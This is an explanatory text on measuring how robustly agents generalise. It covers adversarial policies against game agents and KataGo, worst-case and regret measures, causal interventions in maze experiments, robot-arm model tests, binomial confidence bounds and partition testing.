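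Real adversaries can rarely edit an agent's observations directly. A pedestrian can step into the road, but can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) therefore studies adversaries who are players in the same environment and can influence what the agent sees only by how they move. The agent under attack, called the victim, has a fixed policy, so ordinary reinforcement learning can treat it as part of the environment and search for an opponent that beats it.

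In a game against an opponent, the class of tasks is the set of all opposing strategies. Game theorists measure an agent's weakness by its exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against this agent than against perfect play. Any opponent that researchers train gives a lower bound on exploitability.

### Strong agents with very weak opponents

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat agents in simulated robot games. The agents had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents, while each adversary trained for only 20 million. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, even though it only lay on the ground in contorted positions.

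To find out why this worked, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw and not by getting in its way. But blinding the runner raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, so which runner is better depends on the opponent.

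An evaluator who only tried some strange opponents would have missed the weakness. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in the runner's game and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. The attack also worked less well against some victims. In sumo, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

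Such weaknesses might be limited to mediocre agents, since the runner lost almost half of its ordinary games and none of these agents played as well as a person would. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and its strength depends on how many positions it visits.

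The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo visited ten million positions per move.

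This adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It can only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training it could query KataGo's network. Human experts have since learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. If the players take each colour equally often, no opponent could win more than half of its games against perfect play. The adversary won 97% of its games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47.

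### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are far better than people, an adversary has few legal moves, and people can easily learn to avoid the ring attack. They tested three defences and trained new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the program trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the program. For the third, they replaced the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The results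 below are theirs, except for the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions visited per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
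| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching about 64 positions per move is enough for the December 2023 network to play at a superhuman level. The three defences helped, since attackers won less often than against the undefended program and some attackers stopped working when the program searched more. But none of the defences made the program safe from new attackers, some of which needed only about 5% of the computation used for the program they beat.

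In the nine-round experiment, the measured success rate depended heavily on whether the class of opponents was fixed. With a moderate amount of search, each version of the program soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and the final version also beat the earlier attackers. Testing it only on those attackers would have given a high and nearly uniform success rate. The separately trained attacker then won 81% of its games with another variation on the ring. To a person, the variations look similar and are about equally easy to handle.

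A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against its target. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these attackers had got stuck in training, rather than that their targets were harder to beat, because the final attacker beat every version of the program.

More recently, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a Go network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 published games by the ring attacker, it lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This looks better than the results in the table, but the test was easier and the figures aren't comparable. The 24 games are a fixed set played against a different program, while the win rates in the table come from attackers trained against the program they played.

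According to AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, KataGo now has a transformer-based network that is significantly stronger at about the same speed. The attack results above concern networks from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how a newly trained attacker would do against this one. KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even so, most observers had expected Shin to lose, because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at that handicap.

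### When the worst case is too strict

The lowest success rate depends on a single task, which may be impossible, absurd, or so rare that nobody will ever encounter it. An evaluator can address each of these problems without going back to the average success rate.

If some tasks are impossible or nearly so, the evaluator can measure regret, the gap between the best achievable success rate on a task, v*(x), and the agent's own:

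R(x) = v*(x) − p(x)

Suppose we add an eleventh maze to the class of ten, and a trapdoor there limits every agent to a success rate of 0.40. If the steady and the uneven agent both reach that limit, they have the same lowest success rate, so that measure no longer separates them. Either agent could drop to 0.40 in every other maze without lowering its score. Greatest regret still separates them, because if the best achievable rate in each of the original ten mazes is 1, the steady agent's greatest regret is 0.08 and the uneven agent's is 0.50.

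A minimax-regret policy makes its greatest regret on any task in the class as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best achievable average return, under any distribution over the tasks. When the agent can see which task it is in, this follows because a single policy can achieve the best return on every task, which makes the minimum zero. A policy within ε of the minimum then has a regret of at most ε on each task, and therefore at most ε on average. They also show that training for the highest worst-case return, rather than the lowest worst-case regret, can leave an agent with the wrong goal when some tasks have a low best return.

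If the agent can't tell the tasks apart, some regret is unavoidable. In the two rooms with opposite doors, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in at least one room.

Regret is hard to measure outside small environments because v*(x) is usually unknown, and substituting the best result achieved so far underestimates the regret. Low regret also doesn't mean that the agent is reliable. Schnitzer and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to take five steps to the right, and each step has a probability s of a slip that ends the run, where s differs between tasks. Always moving right is the best policy, so its regret is zero on every task, but its success rate is (1 − s)⁵, which is 90% when s is 0.02 and only 59% when s is 0.1. Regret is useful for judging how good the agent is, but someone who has to rely on the agent also needs to know its success rate.

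If an adversary can create cases in which no agent could succeed, the class should be narrowed to exclude them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a game in which the players share the reward for collecting coins. An unrestricted adversary playing as the agent's partner refused to collect any, and every agent scored zero. No agent could have done better with that partner, so the scores can't be used to judge the agents. The researchers therefore allowed only rational adversaries, meaning those whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible partner. These adversaries still found real weaknesses in some agents, and agents trained against rational adversaries scored well. Gleave and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because even an ideal policy may be open to exploitation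 in a cooperative activity such as driving.

An evaluator can also restrict the adversary's powers or budget. Wang and colleagues object to another team's attack on KataGo, which inserted two extra moves into the game, arguing that anyone who could force a player's moves would have easier ways to win. Tseng and colleagues ask how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker, and whether the program can be made to blunder in ways that a person would not. Such restrictions are reasonable if they describe who or what the agent will face and the developer sets them before seeing any failures.

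For tasks that are possible and realistic but very rare, the share of tasks is often the better measure. An agent that fails on one task in a million has S(0.9) = 99.9999%, but its lowest success rate may be zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many tasks the agent handles and how much harm a failure does. A fleet that handles a million tasks a day will meet such a task about once a day. The share also depends on the distribution of tasks used to measure it. Large rings of stones are rare in ordinary Go games, so a share measured on those games would barely reflect KataGo's weakness, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can create a ring in most games.

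### Which claim each measure suits

The average suits a claim about total output. If a company sends one agent a fixed mixture of jobs and cares only about how many it completes, the uneven agent, which averages 0.935, is better than the steady agent, which averages 0.92. Only the mixture needs to be reported alongside the average.

If the company instead installs one copy of the agent in each of ten buildings, and each building is like one of the ten mazes, each customer gets the success rate for their own building rather than the average. With the uneven agent, half of all attempts in the tenth building fail. The share of tasks is a suitable measure when the company wants to promise how many customers will get acceptable service, and it requires a stated level B as well as a distribution. Some methods can guarantee such a share on untested tasks, provided those tasks come from the same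 distribution.

CVaR is appropriate when the severity of the bad cases matters, or when the mixture of tasks may change by a limited amount. A result for α = 0.1 holds for every new mixture in which no task is more than ten times as common as it was in the original.

The lowest success rate is the right measure for a claim about every task in the class, or when somebody else chooses the task and may want the agent to fail. In a large class, an evaluator can't establish such a claim by sampling alone and must also search for tasks on which the agent fails. If the class includes tasks that no agent can do well, the evaluator can report the greatest regret instead and state where v*(x) comes from.

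A claim that an agent is robust to attack needs to specify what the adversary may observe and do, and how much computation it may use. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, recommends testing safety-critical policies with trained attackers, partly because people would have trouble finding these weaknesses by hand. For example, a person wouldn't expect a robot lying on the ground to be a dangerous opponent.

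The mouse's developer has claimed success in every fixed maze, so the evaluator needs the lowest p(x). The evaluator doesn't need to measure regret instead, because the required level is attainable in every maze in the class. Letting an adversary move the cheese while the mouse is running would test a larger claim than the developer made.

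## A first division into cells: the four-quadrant experiment

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* uses a very simple test class, a square room containing an agent and a reward. The agent starts at a random position, and the rollout ends when it collects the reward. The experiment tests whether the agent can do this wherever the reward is.

Déletang and colleagues trained two agents with the same kind of network. Agent A trained on tasks with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B trained only on tasks with the reward in the southern quadrant. An analyst who didn't know this and tested both agents only on tasks with the reward in the south would find success rates of 0.988 for A and 0.965 for B, and might conclude that both generalise.

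The researchers instead took a starting situation from those test tasks, moved the reward to an arbitrary place in the room, and let the agent run. They did this 1,000 times for each agent, each time recording which quadrant the reward was in and whether the agent collected it.

| Reward location | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test distribution | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Moved to the south | 0.988 | 0.986 |
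| Moved to the west | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| Moved to the east | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| Moved to the north | 0.985 | 0.230 |

Agent A does about equally well in every quadrant, while agent B fails more than three-quarters of the time when the reward is in the north. Déletang and colleagues note that B does worse the farther the reward is from the south, which suggests that some of what it learned carried over to nearby locations. Distance probably doesn't explain everything, because B's success rates in the east and west differ by 20 percentage points even though both should be equally far from the south. That gap is too large to be chance if each quadrant had a few hundred rollouts.

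Some of the CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* showed that training on part of a range doesn't always produce a gap like this. So an evaluator has to measure the gap even when the developer discloses the training tasks.

If the original test tasks all had the reward in the south, B's 0.965 and 0.986 should be estimates of the same success rate. The report doesn't explain why they differ. Chance may account for some of the difference. A test distribution that put about 4% of its rewards outside the south would also account for some of it.

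### Weighting the cells

Once an evaluator has a success rate for each cell, they can calculate the average for any mixture of the cells. If w₁ to w₄ are the shares of tasks in the four quadrants and p₁ to p₄ are the success rates there, the average is

A = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄.

With equal shares, B's average is (0.230 + 0.507 + 0.711 + 0.986)/4, or about 0.61. Other mixtures give very different results for B and almost the same result for A:

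| Share of rewards in the north, east, west and south | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 97% | 0.988 | 0.971 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.987 | 0.609 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.986 | 0.381 |

B's average cannot fall below 0.230, its success rate in the north, under any mixture of the quadrants, as long as the tasks within each quadrant stay the same. If the northern rewards in actual use all lay against the far wall, B's success rate there might no longer be 0.230, and no choice of quadrant weights would correct for the difference.

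Evaluators sometimes choose the weights by accident. If an evaluator runs B 700 times in the south and 100 times in each of the other quadrants, then divides the total successes by 1,000, the result is about 0.835. That number reflects how the evaluator allocated the rollouts as much as how good the agent is. The robotics paper *Memory Without Curation* (2026) also pools its results, but notes that the pooled rate equals the plain mean of its per-task rates because every task had the same number of rollouts.

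Published benchmarks involve the same choice. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks after changing one of seven things, such as the lighting or the robot's starting pose. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 93.3% of the variants with a changed background but only 31.9% of those with a changed starting pose. The plain mean of its seven rates is 71.4%, while the published total is 69.6%. The benchmark has more variants of some kinds than of others. *DIVA* (2026), which uses it, lists 1,599 with a changed camera and 1,142 with changed lighting. Both totals are valid, but they don't describe a particular workplace, where the lighting might change daily while the camera stays the same.

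### Why the evaluator has to set the feature

If Déletang and colleagues had sorted B's ordinary test results by quadrant instead of moving the reward, they would have had little or nothing to sort, because the reward was in the south in those tasks. Even when ordinary results include every value of a feature, the feature may vary together with something else that affects success.

Their grass-and-sand experiment is about this second problem. The agent walks along the stem of a T-shaped maze, then turns left or right. A reward pill lies at one of the two ends, and the floor is either grass or sand. In the ordinary mazes, the floor type always indicates which end has the pill, so an agent can find the pill by looking for it or by looking at the floor.

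The researchers trained one agent on the two matching mazes only, and another on all four combinations of floor and pill location. To test them, they started from a matching maze and then decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other end. These are the estimated probabilities that each agent went to the end with the pill, based on 1,000 rollouts:

| | Trained on two mazes | Trained on all four |
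|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, ordinary mazes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, ordinary mazes | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill set to the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |

The agents were nearly indistinguishable in ordinary mazes, but when the researchers set the pill's location independently of the floor, the success rate of the agent trained on two mazes fell from about 0.99 to about 0.5.

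Causal analysis has a notation for this difference. P(left | pill left) is the probability that the agent goes left in those mazes where the pill happens to be on the left. P(left | do(pill left)) is the probability that it goes left when somebody has put the pill there. With f standing for the floor type, the two can be written as

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) P(f | pill left)

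P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) P(f),

where each sum runs over grass and sand. The agent's behaviour in each kind of maze, the first factor, is the same in both lines. Only the weights differ. In ordinary mazes a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the mazes where the agent would fail have a weight of zero. The second line, known as the adjustment formula, weights each floor by how common it is overall.

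A success rate of one half could also come from an agent that turns at random. The researchers ruled this out by setting the floor type as well as the pill's location. The agent that had been trained on two mazes went to the end that usually matches the floor with probability 0.996 for one floor type and 0.987 for the other, wherever the pill was. (The report's description of the mazes and its table disagree about which floor goes with which end, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) So the agent found the pill almost every time in the two cells where the floor matched the pill's location, and at most about 3% of the time in the two where it didn't, which averages to about one half.

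Sorting ordinary results can also suggest a weakness that doesn't exist. Suppose a maze generator puts 90% of its northern rewards in cluttered mazes, but only 10% of its southern ones. An agent succeeds in 95% of open mazes and 55% of cluttered mazes, wherever the reward is. Its ordinary results would show a success rate of 59% in the north and 91% in the south, but the two rates would be equal if the evaluator moved the reward at random in every maze. The evaluator needs this intervention to find out whether the reward's location matters. For northern rewards from this generator, 59% is still the right forecast, because most of them are in cluttered mazes.

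An evaluator with a simulator can intervene simply by drawing the feature at random, independently of everything else about the task. Knowing which feature to suspect is harder. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor was easy to spot in their maze, but that finding the right hypothesis can take a lot of work in general.

Interventions can also take place during a rollout. In another of their experiments, a floor cue at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end. An agent with internal memory and one without both chose correctly at least 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that the agent without memory was walking along one wall as a reminder, so they pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with memory still chose correctly 99.6% of the time, but the agent without memory did so only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the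 other. This failure counts against robust generalisation only if the task class includes such pushes.

### The same test on robot arms

Several studies from 2026 ran similar tests on vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. These models learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, but an evaluator can divide their tasks in the same way.

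Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, put five objects on a simulated table and asked a model called SmolVLA to grasp one of them. In training, each object appeared in only three of five regions, so training covered every object and every region, but not every pairing. The model's success rate was 44% on familiar pairings and 0% on new ones. It still grasped some object in 31% of runs with new pairings, compared with 57% of runs with familiar ones, so it hadn't lost the ability to grasp.

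In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one but left the instruction unchanged. Five of six models then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the object's new position in 42 of 200 runs. The familiar scene, the familiar instruction or both could have led the arms to the old position, so the researchers next kept the scene and changed the instruction. Three models went to the position used in the scene's original task. The other three, including π₀.₅ in most runs, went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

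An intervention can introduce its own confounder. In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object in a place that another training task had used, so the arm might have reached it by repeating a movement learned in training. Excluding those cases left 29 of the 42 successes. The researchers then blocked the part of the network through which the instruction acts directly on the arm's movements, and the count rose from 29 to 64. In the original scenes, the blocked model still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs, so tests on those scenes alone would not have revealed that this part of the network was causing failures elsewhere.

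It helps to record what the agent does when it fails. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on one group of tasks seen from the left and another seen from the right, then swapped the camera views. Their baseline model never completed the requested task. It scored 0.73 on a measure of how often it instead did a task from the other group, which had been paired with that view in training. This suggests that the model used the camera angle to select a task, and that it failed not only because the requested task was harder to see from the new angle.

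### How much 250 rollouts can show

If the reward was equally likely to land anywhere in the room, each quadrant got about 250 of the 1,000 rollouts. Déletang and colleagues don't give the actual counts or confidence intervals, and they warn that with limited samples an analyst could underestimate how likely a failure is. The calculations below assume 250 rollouts per quadrant.

The rates in their tables are not simply successes divided by rollouts. The researchers began with a flat prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any rollouts, and then updated it. After s successes in n rollouts, this gives a probability distribution for the success rate called Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). Its mean is

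(s + 1)/(n + 2),

as if the evaluator had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The method is still common in robotics, where *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses it to plot how uncertain each success rate is.

For 250 successes in 250 rollouts, the mean is 251/252, or 0.996, the highest value possible with that many rollouts. The 0.996 that appears so often in the grass-and-sand results most likely also represents a perfect record, since each combination of floor and pill location had about 250 rollouts there too.

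The imaginary failure matters more when there are few rollouts. Five successes in five rollouts give a mean of only 0.857, and an untested cell gets 0.5, which a reader could mistake for a measurement. Readers also can't tell the number of rollouts from the mean. A's 0.988 in the south could come from 248 successes in 250 rollouts or from 80 in 80, so the table doesn't show whether A ever failed there. Evaluators should publish s and n for every cell.

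A confidence bound shows how low the true success rate could plausibly be. The exact bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is the value L that satisfies

Pr(at least s successes in n rollouts, if the success rate is L) = 0.05.

If the true rate were lower than L, a result at least as good as the one observed would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Across repeated evaluations, L calculated this way will be at or below the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. L is the fifth percentile of a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution, which statistical software can compute.

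Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that this guarantee makes a two-sided exact interval for n rollouts longer than the best approximate ones by about 1/n on average. For 250 rollouts, that is only 0.4 percentage points. The formula in most introductory textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is much worse. After 250 successes in 250 rollouts, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 1 to 1, which would mean that the agent can't fail.

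If there are no failures, the exact bound L comes from setting Lⁿ, the probability of n successes in a row, equal to 0.05, so L is the nth root of 0.05. For n = 250 this is 0.988, which means that a perfect record still allows a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. This upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. Drug-safety researchers use this rule of three to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups such as an age group. For one cell of a task class, n is the number of rollouts in that cell, not the total. The rule also bounds the success rate when every run fails, so SmolVLA's zero successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

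### Four statements at once

Each of these bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If an evaluator publishes one for each of four quadrants, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of bounds. Each bound then has at most a 1.25% chance of being wrong, and all four hold together with at least 95% confidence, even if their errors are related.

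| Failures in 250 rollouts | Mean success rate under a flat prior | Highest plausible failure rate, one cell | Highest plausible failure rate, four cells at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.992 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

If A failed twice in each quadrant, its success rate is at least 0.968 in all four, with 95% confidence. That would support a claim that the rate is at least 0.95 in every quadrant, but not that it is at least 0.99.

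Correcting for the number of settings tested can decide whether an agent passes. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for customers who can't look inside an agent they receive from a supplier. They ran each agent 10,000 times at each of nine combinations of sensor noise and action noise. They accepted it at a combination only if the upper bound on its failure rate was below 5%, with 90% confidence that all nine bounds held. One agent, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of the rollouts without noise. For that setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the agent would have passed. The correction for nine settings raised the bound to 5.10%, so they rejected the agent.

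The evaluator doesn't always need the correction. Suppose they decide in advance to make only one claim, that every quadrant has a success rate of at least 0.95, and to make it only if all four separate bounds reach 0.95. If the claim is false, at least one quadrant has a true rate below 0.95, and that quadrant has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of making a false claim is at most 5% even without the correction. The evaluator does need the correction when they publish four separate bounds, or when they look at the results before reporting the quadrants that passed.

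The correction for four statements is also necessary when someone picks the worst quadrant after seeing the results, but B fails too often for this to matter. If B succeeded in 57 of 250 rollouts in the north, 127 in the east and 178 in the west, which is close to the published rates, then its true success rates there are at most about 0.29, 0.58 and 0.78, even with the correction.

All these bounds assume that the rollouts in a cell are independent draws from the same distribution of tasks. GS and colleagues met this condition by resetting the simulator before every rollout and drawing a new starting state and new noise. An agent that carries memories from one rollout to the next could violate it.

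The bounds also apply only to the trained agent tested. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) notes that its intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so a retrained agent needs new rollouts. Agents of the same type can differ widely. A version of the robot model π₀ was among the five in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that almost always went to the old location. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), another version of π₀, trained for different tasks, had a success rate at cleaning a dish of 85% with objects in random positions and 87% with objects in familiar ones.

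### What a good result in every cell leaves open

A cell's success rate is an average over the tasks in it, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. For each cell k,

p_k ≥ min p(x), over all x in cell k.

The lowest of the four cell rates is therefore never below the success rate on the worst task in the whole class, so a low cell rate can disprove a claim of uniform performance. B's success rate in the north is at most about 0.29, so B must succeed at most about 29% of the time in at least one northern location. This disproves a claim that p(x) ≥ 0.9 everywhere in the room, even if the evaluator doesn't know which location falls short.

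The inequality doesn't imply that a high cell success rate means a high worst-task success rate, for the same reason that the overall average couldn't distinguish the two agents in the invented room of 400 squares. If the reward is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares in a quadrant, an agent with a cell success rate of 0.99 might succeed 99% of the time on every square, for a worst-task success rate of 0.99, or always succeed on 99 squares and never on the last, for a worst-task success rate of zero.

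A single success rate in LIBERO-Plus can combine very different results. With a changed camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time overall, but 88.3% on one group of tasks and less than 40% on two others. Smaller cells would still contain different tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model was run once on each of the benchmark's 10,030 variants and succeeded on 8,027. *RoboSeed* notes that one run per variant can't show how reliably the model would repeat any one of those results.

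Déletang and colleagues call their division into quadrants a crude first approximation and suggest looking at B again with smaller cells. Only B's results give an evaluator an obvious place to look, but A's rule out fewer failures than they appear to. If an evaluator draws 250 reward locations at random from a quadrant of 100 squares, about eight of the squares will never be tested.

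## Deciding which cells to draw and how many

An evaluator can split the four quadrants into smaller cells, but every split leaves fewer rollouts for each cell, and the benefit depends on where the boundaries are. Software testers have studied this trade-off since the 1980s. For them, a task is one input to a program, and the task class is every input that the program should handle. In partition testing, they divide the inputs into cells and run at least one input from each. In random testing, they draw inputs from the whole class without using cells.

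Partition testing is more systematic than random testing, but early comparisons found that it was not significantly better at finding at least one failure, as Ntafos (2001) recounts in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, note that testers usually thought of random testing as the worst case, but their simulations suggested that it may often be more cost-effective.

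### What cells add to random testing

Let e be the average failure rate over the class. If an evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs each once, the probability of seeing at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Now divide the class into cells. Cell k contains a share w_k of the tasks, the agent's failure rate there is e_k, and the evaluator runs n_k rollouts in it. The probability of at least one failure becomes

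P(cells) = 1 − Π (1 − e_k)^(n_k),

where Π multiplies the terms for all the cells.

In the invented room of 400 squares, one agent always fails on a block of 20 squares in the north-east corner, four squares wide and five deep, and succeeds everywhere else. With 20 rollouts, the chance of catching it depends on how the evaluator divides the room:

| Division of the room | Chance of at least one failure in 20 rollouts |
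|---|---|
| No cells | 64% |
| Four quadrants, five rollouts in each | 67% |
| 20 columns, one rollout in each | 68% |
| 20 blocks, five squares wide and four deep, one rollout in each | 84% |
| 20 blocks, four squares wide and five deep, one rollout in each | 100% |
| 20 cells that each contain one failing square, one rollout in each | 64% |

Dividing the tasks into cells helps only when the boundaries separate tasks on which the agent fails from tasks on which it succeeds. The quadrants barely help, because the agent still succeeds on 80% of the squares in the north-east. Blocks that match the failing block exactly guarantee finding a failure, but turning the same blocks by 90 degrees lowers the chance to 84%. Cells that each contain an equal share of the failing squares don't help at all.

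*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* calls a cell homogeneous if either every input in it reveals an error or none does, and credits the computer scientists Weyuker and Jeng with observing that sampling from such cells works best. Nobody knows the boundaries of these cells in advance, so real methods can only approximate them. For an agent, a homogeneous cell is one where all tasks have about the same success rate, and a single rollout of a task isn't enough to measure its rate.

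Cells do come with one guarantee. Suppose the evaluator gives each cell rollouts in proportion to its size, so that n_k = n·w_k. The probability of seeing no failure is then

Π (1 − e_k)^(n·w_k) = [Π (1 − e_k)^(w_k)]ⁿ ≤ [Σ w_k(1 − e_k)]ⁿ = (1 − e)ⁿ.

The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The last expression is the probability that random testing finds no failures. Proportional sampling is therefore at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, however the cells are drawn and wherever the agent fails. The two methods are equally likely to find one only if every cell has the same failure rate. The one practical difficulty is that n·w_k must be a whole number, which is awkward for very small cells.

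Chen and Yu, who studied this rule in the 1990s, also proved that under certain conditions no other allocation has the same guarantee. To see why, suppose cell k gets n_k rollouts, fewer than its proportional share of n·w_k, and the agent fails on a tiny fraction ε of the tasks in that cell and nowhere else. Testing by cell then catches a failure with probability about n_k·ε, which is lower than random testing's probability of about n·w_k·ε.

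An uneven allocation therefore relies on a guess about where the failures are. Suppose the evaluator of the room suspects the south-west corner, runs 10 of the 20 rollouts on a block of 20 squares there, and spreads the other 10 over the remaining 380 squares. The chance of seeing a failure falls from 64% to 42%. If the evaluator had suspected the north-east corner, where the agent does fail, they would have been certain to see a failure. A less uneven allocation is safer. With 16 rollouts spread over the whole room and 4 in the suspected corner, the chance is 56% if the suspicion is wrong and still 100% if it is right.

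Whether such a bet makes sense depends on what the cells are for. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) distinguish two uses of cells. Testers can gain confidence in a program by drawing cells that cover everything it should do, or look for failures by concentrating cells on a part they expect to be faulty. An evaluator can do both but has to report the results separately, because pooling them would distort the agent's average.

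Proportional cells also make the estimate of that average more precise. With n random rollouts, its variance is A(1 − A)/n, where A is the average success rate. Proportional cells reduce the variance by Σ w_k(p_k − A)²/n, so the gain again depends on how much the cells differ. For the agent that Déletang and colleagues trained with rewards only in the south, four equal quadrants would cut the variance by 32%, so 1,000 rollouts would give about the same precision as 1,470 random ones. For the agent they trained on the whole room, the quadrants would barely change the variance.

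### The price of smaller cells

A claim about every cell needs enough rollouts in each. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 rollouts without a failure, spread as evenly as possible over the cells, and the evaluator wants upper bounds on the failure rates that all hold together with 95% confidence:

| Cells | Rollouts per cell | Highest plausible failure rate in a cell | Total clean rollouts needed to lower this to 1% |
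|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 4 | 250 | 1.7% | about 1,700 |
| 16 | 62 or 63 | 9% | about 9,200 |
| 64 | 15 or 16 | 37% | about 46,000 |
| 256 | at most 4 | 88% | about 218,000 |

With 256 cells, an agent that succeeds in every test rollout could still fail most of the time in any one cell. The main cause is that each cell gets only four rollouts, though the correction for making 256 statements at once also contributes. Even without the correction, the upper bound on a cell's failure rate would be 53% after four rollouts with no failures.

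If the agent never fails, fine cells don't give stronger evidence about individual tasks. For example, 10,000 rollouts without a failure on random squares of the 400-square room limit the average failure rate to 0.03%. Each square makes up 1/400 of the class, so no square's failure rate can exceed 400 times that limit, or 12%. Splitting the same 10,000 rollouts into 25 per square, with each square as its own cell, gives a bound of 30% with the correction for multiple cells and 11% without it. Cells are more useful when the agent does fail, because they show where. They are also more useful when the test distribution rarely draws some part of the class, because the evaluator can then give that part enough rollouts.

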